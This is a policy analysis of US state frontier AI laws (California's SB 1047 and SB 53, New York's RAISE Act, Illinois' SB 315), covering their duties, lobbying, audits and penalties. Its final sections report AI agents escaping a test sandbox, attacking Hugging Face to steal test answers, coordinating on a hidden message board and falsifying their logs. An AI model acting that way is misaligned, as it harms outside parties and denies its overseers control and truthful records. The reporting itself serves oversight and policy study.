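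1. record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for
2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
3. repeat these checks before each later use on that scale
4. keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
5. be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models

The idea resembles the identity checks that banks make to detect money laundering. It would have let California learn about a large training run by a company that had never announced one. The checks would have been easy to evade, though, because a customer could divide its work among several providers or lie about its intentions. The fines would also have been small for a cloud company, at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

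### How the state would have enforced it

The attorney general could have sued over any violation, but fines for breaking the safety duties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

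The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. An order delaying the launch of a developer's main product could have cost the developer more than the fine.

In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This comparison would have put a developer with weaker precautions than its rivals at greater legal risk, but it would have helped all developers defend themselves if the whole industry was careless.

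### What the August amendments removed

Wiener weakened the bill before the final votes. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August 2024. The main changes addressed complaints from Anthropic, investors and people who build on open-weight models.

| Subject | Before August | Final bill | Who had pressed for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines before any harm | Available for unsafe practices | Only for an imminent threat to public safety | Anthropic |
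| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board inside an existing agency | Anthropic |
| Safety certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury | Startups and their investors |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | Industry critics |
| Fine-tuning | Threshold in operations only | Cost must also exceed $10 million | Open-source developers |

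Some supporters thought these changes had gutted the bill. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus quoted a summary by the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz, which said the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Wiener had narrowed enforcement before harm, but the final text still let the attorney general seek a court order over any violation, and a fine where there was an imminent threat.

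Anthropic had written in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now believed the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but it wasn't certain and still found parts of the bill troubling. This was well short of an endorsement, but it was the most favourable position any large developer took.

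### Who campaigned for and against the bill

Most of the industry still opposed the amended bill. OpenAI preferred federal regulation and worried about legal uncertainty in California, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill could make the state a bad place to develop AI. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also campaigned against it. In all, 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

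Researchers were divided over the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, also supported it. More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier developers publicly urged Newsom to sign, in some cases against their employer's position. Critics included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

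Eight California members of Congress, all Democrats like Wiener and Newsom, took the unusual step of opposing a state bill. They included Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, whose districts are in or near Silicon Valley. In a letter to Newsom, they called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The amendments didn't satisfy them. In a follow-up letter to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited Wiener with adding flexibility and clarity but still found substantial problems with how the bill worked. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, also opposed the bill.

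The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly vote was six short of that.

### The main objections and the replies

Many critics worried about the bill's effect on open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them or control what people do with them, so a duty to prevent misuse might lead it to stop publishing. Startups and universities that rely on free models would then lose them.

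The final bill partly addressed this. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and anyone who did expensive fine-tuning became responsible for the result. Because of an oddity in the wording, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million didn't count as a derivative of the original. But the original developer's protocol still had to deal with people who removed the safeguards. If a model was safe only because of safeguards that anyone could remove, a careful developer would have had to keep its weights private. So the bill would have restricted open release of the most dangerous models, and the underlying disagreement was about whether it should.

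In his veto message, Newsom (2024) raised a different objection, that the bill regulated models rather than their uses. He wrote that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Regulating by use makes sense for a system that screens job applicants, because the employer's choices determine much of the harm. It works badly for weapons or cyberattacks, because a person who wants help with a pathogen can ask a general chatbot and has no reason to register as a high-risk user. The developer can test once whether the model can provide that help, before millions of people have access to it.

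*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature. Newsom similarly wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) countered that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and required no licence. The bill mostly let developers choose their own tests, so it depended less on settled science than a law prescribing tests would have.

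The objection was more convincing about audits. Developers would have had to hire auditors from January 2026, but the state had until January 2027 to write binding audit rules. The first auditors would have had to rely on "best practices", few of which existed.

Meta warned that the bill would make California less attractive to AI companies, which raised the possibility that some would leave. But the bill defined a developer by the model it trained, not by where it had its offices, so moving to Texas would not clearly have exempted a company. The company might also have had to give up Californian customers, and even then the state could have argued that the law still applied. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco after California passed SB 53 in 2025, but that law is less demanding, so this is only weak evidence of what they would have done under SB 1047.

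The remaining objection was that the federal government should regulate AI safety. Lofgren, who welcomed the veto, thought federal rules would make compliance easier for companies, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. One national law would be simpler than fifty state laws, and the federal government has classified knowledge of weapons that California lacks. But the bill would not have applied where it conflicted with federal law, so it would not have prevented Congress from acting. Newsom also rejected the objection, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. By September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

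### Did a size threshold give false security?

Newsom's best-known argument was that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous, or more so.

This is an odd reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to cover more models, but the veto left California without any of these duties for models of any size. The argument works only if the complacency caused by the bill would have outweighed the protection it gave, and Newsom offered no evidence for that. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed these comments while there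 was still time to change the bill.

The threshold did have a flaw, however. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $120 million when the bill took effect, and that the price of computing then halved. The same training run would now cost $60 million, and the bill would not cover a new model of that size. The state agency could have lowered the number of operations, but this wouldn't have helped, because the model would still have cost less than the required $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the bill would have exempted larger and larger models, which is close to what Newsom feared. An amendment letting the agency adjust the dollar figure as well could have fixed this.

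Events so far have given Wiener more support. The incidents that alarmed California in 2026, in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all among the largest developers. But similar incidents at small developers may go unnoticed, because those companies have fewer staff to detect them and fewer outsiders asking about them. Powerful abilities also spread within months to open-weight models, many of which come from developers outside California's reach. A size threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose whom to regulate first, but it can't protect people from developers the law doesn't cover.

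Newsom also seems to have changed his mind about size thresholds. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same compute threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies. If a size threshold misleads the public, it should mislead them more when the duties attached to it are weaker. He may have accepted the threshold in SB 53 because lighter duties would burden the industry less if it turned out to be wrong. That would suggest the burden on companies influenced the veto at least as much as the choice of threshold.

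Wiener told Mission Local in September 2026 that he believed SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's breakout, in which agents escaped an internal test and attacked another company. The bill's wording gives him a good case. Its definition of an incident included critical failures of control and a model acting autonomously without a user's request, with no exception for internal tests. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that stealing the answers to a cybersecurity test did not, and a court might have agreed.

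Even a prompt report would have come after the breakout. SB 1047's audits might have helped more, since they would have begun several months before it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that California could have started to set up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent such incidents. Calvin is not a neutral source, because he had worked for one of the bill's sponsors, and nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness the agents exploited.

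### What the failed bill changed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state develop safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June.

A few weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand SB 53, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53 kept SB 1047's provisions on published safety documents, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but left out the shutdown capability and mandatory audits. The link between the two bills is unusually clear because the governor created the group in response to SB 1047, and Wiener, who also wrote that bill, used the group's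 findings to write SB 53. The veto therefore led to a law mostly about what companies disclose, instead of one that regulates testing and release.

Developers also had to take public positions on specific duties. Wiener counted this as a success, and Anthropic's letters support him, because they committed the company to a position on which safety rules were acceptable. OpenAI's position changed more. Its leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but after the 2026 breakout they called for SB 53 to be stronger, according to Mission Local. The breakout probably explains that change better than the SB 1047 debate two years earlier. Neither company's statements show that SB 1047 changed how it tested its models.

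In September 2026, Newsom revived ideas from the bill he had vetoed by ordering state agencies to recommend how California could require a kill switch and outside evaluation. The order did not itself require developers to build in a kill switch. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) attributed the reversal to public alarm about AI. Kuang also described Newsom as a likely presidential candidate, which gave him another reason to respond.

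The resulting recommendations go further than SB 1047. They would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and allow limits on AI systems that design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, which fits Newsom's earlier objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models.

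Wiener now says that the bill's critics were wrong and that Newsom should have signed it. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that the state could update that law as threats changed. Lofgren and Khanna said they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still thinks regulation should come from the federal government.

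Wiener may be able to help with that, since he won the congressional seat Pelosi was leaving in November 2026. He wants federal requirements for testing, audits and a kill switch, but opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). In late November, Newsom had less than six weeks left as governor. He was "ready to go" on new legislation but was waiting for legislative leaders to agree to a special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026).

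## What do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

In the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which shaped SB 53, Newsom's experts recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state would let developers choose their own safety measures, because they know far more about their models than any official does, but would give outsiders ways to check what the companies report. The experts cited cigarette companies as a warning, because those companies had found evidence of harm in their own research and hidden it from the public.

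Much of this advice became law when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The opening findings of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeat several of the experts' principles almost word for word. The experts had recommended whistleblower protection, publication and third-party evaluation to make developers more transparent, but the matching sentence in SB 53 leaves out evaluation. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, in July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it from the final text.

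### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 but no minimum training cost. The count includes any fine-tuning or other later training, so a developer can't avoid the law by starting with a smaller model and training it further. A company that has trained or started to train a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the law's duties.

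Outsiders can't easily tell which companies these are. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS found only three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, whereas Brookings expected the law to cover five to eight companies. CSIS's count is probably too low because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that register with them, which should partly answer the question in 2027.

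### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The framework must also address risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

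Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of its release. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in the system cards they already publish with new models.

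A model can be dangerous before its release, for example if its developer lets it write code on internal systems. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and officials keep them confidential.

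"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
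- evaded the control of its developer or user

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury.

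That last condition is a serious weakness. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights but nobody has yet been hurt, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the state, whereas SB 1047 might have. A stolen model is dangerous mainly because of what the thieves might do with it later, so a report made only after someone is injured is much less useful as a warning.

The whistleblower rules are also narrower than SB 1047's, because they cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously within the company and update them monthly on the company's response. If such an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove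 by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law.

### How the law holds companies to their own rules

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. Each company chooses which tests to run and the level of risk at which it must stop. The requirement to comply is the most important part of the law because it makes those choices legally binding.

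Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before each new model is released, outside experts will test whether it can help with biological weapons. If the developer skips the test to meet a launch date, it has violated the law, even though no statute mentions such a test. If it also tells the public that the test took place, it has probably violated a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

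*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. California legislators would struggle to write a good test for biological risk, and it would soon be out of date. Under SB 53, a company can improve its tests without waiting for legislators. It must also explain publicly why it has abandoned a promise, whereas previously it could have dropped the promise quietly.

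Holding companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. A developer that promises only to "consider" outside testing can hardly break that promise, unlike one that promises to do the testing. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to each subject, but the company can comply even if that approach is poor.

A developer can also weaken its framework. It has 30 days to publish a change, so it could drop a promised test, release a model the next day and disclose the change weeks later. The model's transparency report must summarise the steps taken under the framework, which would limit what the developer could hide.

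The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. A company might break several duties at once, but even ten maximum penalties would equal only a little over two hours of that spending. Bad publicity and the reaction of customers or investors probably deter companies more than the fine does. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones don't face these fines.

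### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed the original, stricter version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

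The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which made those amendments, replaced the original text with one largely copied from California's law. For example, its list of AI's benefits to New Yorkers includes "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is the third such state law and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act combines California's framework and whistleblower rules with New York's registration and faster reporting.

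| Subject | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds; only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research exempt | Same thresholds as California |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one occurred; same 24-hour rule |
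| Outside audits | Optional; developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part | Optional; same disclosure | Compulsory every year for large developers |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle critical safety risks; anonymous channel at large developers | No provisions in the Act | Similar to California; separate protection for any employee who reports a violation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
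| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general sues |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Some summaries of these laws contain mistakes. CSIS, for example, gives Illinois a 15-day reporting limit, but the statute sets 72 hours. CSIS also says California's SB 53 starts in 2027, but Goodwin confirms that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

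The frameworks that California and New York require cover the same ten subjects, but New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks as identical. The added detail gives New York's regulator better grounds to object to a vague framework. The regulator can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements without new legislation, while California's agencies can only recommend that legislators change SB 53's definitions. New York's advantage depends on whether the department responsible, which supervises banks and insurers, hires people who understand frontier models.

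New York and Illinois both require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and to share the cost of running the regulator. A developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence but is much weaker, because the statutes do not explicitly allow officials to refuse a properly completed statement on safety grounds. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid fees.

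### What an auditor would check

Illinois has the strongest verification requirements of the three states. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes.

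The auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general's access to the report is also subject to redactions.

These audits would help outsiders see whether a company does what its framework promises, a problem that California left unsolved. An auditor could find that the promised biological test never happened, or that fewer people guard the model weights than the company claims. But the auditor's task is to check compliance, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient even with a fixed fee.

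California has since begun to regulate AI auditors. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations", which would assess AI systems and models.

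The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813 called these organisations "effectively super-auditors" because they could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum, which an Illinois audit does not do. However, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad assessment can choose not to ask for one.

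The two laws reverse the order planned in SB 1047, under which audits could have begun before the audit rules existed. California will have registered auditors but still doesn't require frontier developers to use them. Illinois will need auditors a year before California must have its register in place. OpenAI supported both Californian bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them and warned of separate auditing rules for one state.

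### When a federal standard can replace a state one

Legislators in all three states expected that Congress or a federal agency might eventually regulate frontier AI, so they included clauses that let developers follow an equivalent federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements.
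2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
3. The state treats compliance with that standard as compliance with its own law, and a breach of it as a violation of state law.

A designated document can be guidance that carries no federal penalty. But once a developer has chosen to rely on it, the state can penalise the developer for not following it.

In California and New York, the clauses cover only incident reporting. If a federal rule gave developers ten days to report, California could accept it because its own limit is fifteen days, but New York probably couldn't because its limit is 72 hours. New York would also require copies of any reports that developers sent to federal authorities instead of to the state.

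The Illinois clause lets a federal standard replace the state's framework and audit duties as well, but the conditions are harder to meet. The federal standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal law that required only published frameworks would leave the Illinois audits in force unless Congress expressly displaced them.

Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses make courts less likely to find the state laws impliedly preempted by a later federal law, because companies could comply with both. The clauses would not protect the state laws from a federal law that expressly banned state regulation.

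### Who influenced whom?

CSIS compared six state bills with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, commitments that 20 companies made tied to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All of them called for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. State bills that stayed close to what companies already did became law, and the stricter ones failed or lost their strictest provisions. SB 1047, which would have required a kill switch, failed. Legislators removed the outside evaluation requirement from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act.

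Illinois is a partial exception, since its legislators kept compulsory audits. This may have been easier because the audits don't start until 2028. The legislators also acted a few months after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had worried even a White House generally opposed to AI regulation. It is a guess that this worry helped the bill, but the outcome suggests that states can pass requirements that go beyond existing industry practice.

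CSIS argues that the laws and the companies' frameworks evolved together, and doubts that Europe exported its rules to the American states. Its reason is that the same people worked on many of them. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California Report and vice-chaired another of the Code's working groups. The same few developers commented on every proposal. The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which CSIS considers the first internationally influential document on governing frontier models.

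Shared authors are good evidence that ideas spread, but they don't show whether laws influenced companies or the reverse. The laws' texts are better evidence for some of these links. New York plainly copied California, and Illinois drew on both. The findings in California's and New York's laws acknowledge that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry practice, which shows that companies also influenced the legislators. SB 53 therefore didn't cause those companies to create their frameworks.

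However, that practice came partly from governments. At Seoul, the companies had promised them that they would publish safety frameworks, in a text that CSIS thinks probably emerged from weeks of negotiation with the companies. State legislators who copied industry practice a year later were therefore partly copying what other governments had already obtained.

For developers that already had voluntary frameworks, any effect of the state laws should be easiest to find in the duties those frameworks didn't impose. These developers must now report incidents and internal risks to a state agency, undergo a compulsory audit, and face legal action by an attorney general if they break their commitments.

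## Have the state laws changed what developers do?

Only California's SB 53 can be judged so far, because the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 2027. In its first eleven months, SB 53 made companies' safety promises enforceable and led to some new documents. There is much less evidence that it changed how developers test, secure or release models. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, state officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it.

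### What developers published

Most of the companies that SB 53 covers already had safety frameworks. Much of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had also followed a voluntary policy since 2023, and in December 2025 it published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the California law. SB 53 clearly caused that publication, but a company can document its existing practice without changing it.

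KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises in their frameworks to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 allows this if a company publishes the change and its reasons. The law may have encouraged companies to weaken their promises, because a promise to pause became enforceable in January. But competition also gave them a reason to do so, and some may have acted before the law took effect.

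Reporting incidents to a state government is a newer duty. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through an industry body, though the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they used the agreement. SB 53 gives the state a right to some of this information, but outsiders can't count the reports because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, assessments of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an anonymised annual summary of incidents, according to the online explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

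Legislators don't seem to know much more than the public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which held a hearing on the OpenAI attack on 10 August. She said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

An early test of the duty to follow a framework came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in its framework.

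The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework promised at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

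OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. This weakens its position more than the dispute over wording does. A cautious company that can't reliably measure the ability a safeguard depends on would apply the safeguard when in doubt. But SB 53 doesn't require caution beyond what the framework promises, and OpenAI both wrote the framework and was the first to interpret it.

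The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Bauer-Kahan's remark six months later suggests that no public finding had settled the matter by then. The accusation led OpenAI to explain its reasoning, which is a level 1 effect, but there is no sign that it changed the model or the release.

### Is the penalty large enough to matter?

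Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, roughly the smallest that SB 53 can penalise, is about to launch a model and realises it has skipped a promised test. Running the test would delay the launch by a week. If it launches without the test, there is a 50% chance that the attorney general will prove a violation and win the maximum penalty of $1 million.

The expected penalty is therefore $0.5 million. A week's revenue is $500 million divided by 52, or about $9.6 million. A company that cared only about these two numbers would launch, even if it were certain to pay the full $1 million.

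This comparison exaggerates the cost of waiting, because customers would keep paying for the developer's existing models during the delay. Some of the new model's sales would also arrive later instead of disappearing. If the new model accounts for 10% of revenue, the delay puts off less than $1 million:

| Case | Expected penalty | Revenue put off by a week's delay |
|---|---|---|
| One violation; all revenue waits for the launch | $0.5 million | $9.6 million |
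| One violation; 10% of revenue waits | $0.5 million | $0.96 million |
| Two violations; 10% of revenue waits | $1 million | $0.96 million |
| One violation; 10% of revenue waits, at a company with $20 billion in revenue | $0.5 million | $38 million |

The penalty exceeds the deferred revenue only in the third case. That case is realistic for a small developer, since skipping a test and then telling the public that it took place could count as two violations. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the attorney general would need to allege more than seventy violations, at the same fifty per cent odds, for the penalty to exceed the deferred revenue. Those odds are probably too high, given how much room OpenAI found to argue about its framework, and a court could set a penalty well below the maximum.

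The calculation leaves out some consequences that may matter more than the fine. A developer with a proven violation could lose large customers, such as banks and hospitals, that have to justify their choice of supplier. It would also have more trouble recruiting safety researchers. Repeated violations would do more damage than the table shows, because a court or customer could more easily forgive one disputed reading of a framework than a pattern of violations.

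A developer that violates the law also risks prompting stricter legislation. The industry accepted SB 53 partly because the alternatives were stricter, and an obvious violation would strengthen the case for compulsory audits. However, this threat deters each company less than it would if that company bore the whole burden of a new law, because all developers would share the burden while the violator kept the full benefit of launching early.

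### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment without internet access, and had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Without being told to, the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

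The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents were communicating secretly, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared them with what was known in July:

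| Incident that a developer must report | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, because the damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
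| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth category requires an incident to meet three conditions. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was unclear whether the first, deception, was met, because there was no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified logs make that condition much easier to satisfy.

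Under the second condition, SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI had designed this evaluation to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met the condition. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly than it is written, as covering the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

They consider the third condition the hardest, because an attack that did limited damage and injured no one falls far short of mass casualties. But hundreds of agents had worked together against an outside company while deceiving their developer, and a much larger disaster could plausibly begin that way. OpenAI also cited the attack as a reason to slow some of its training, which suggests it thought the danger had grown.

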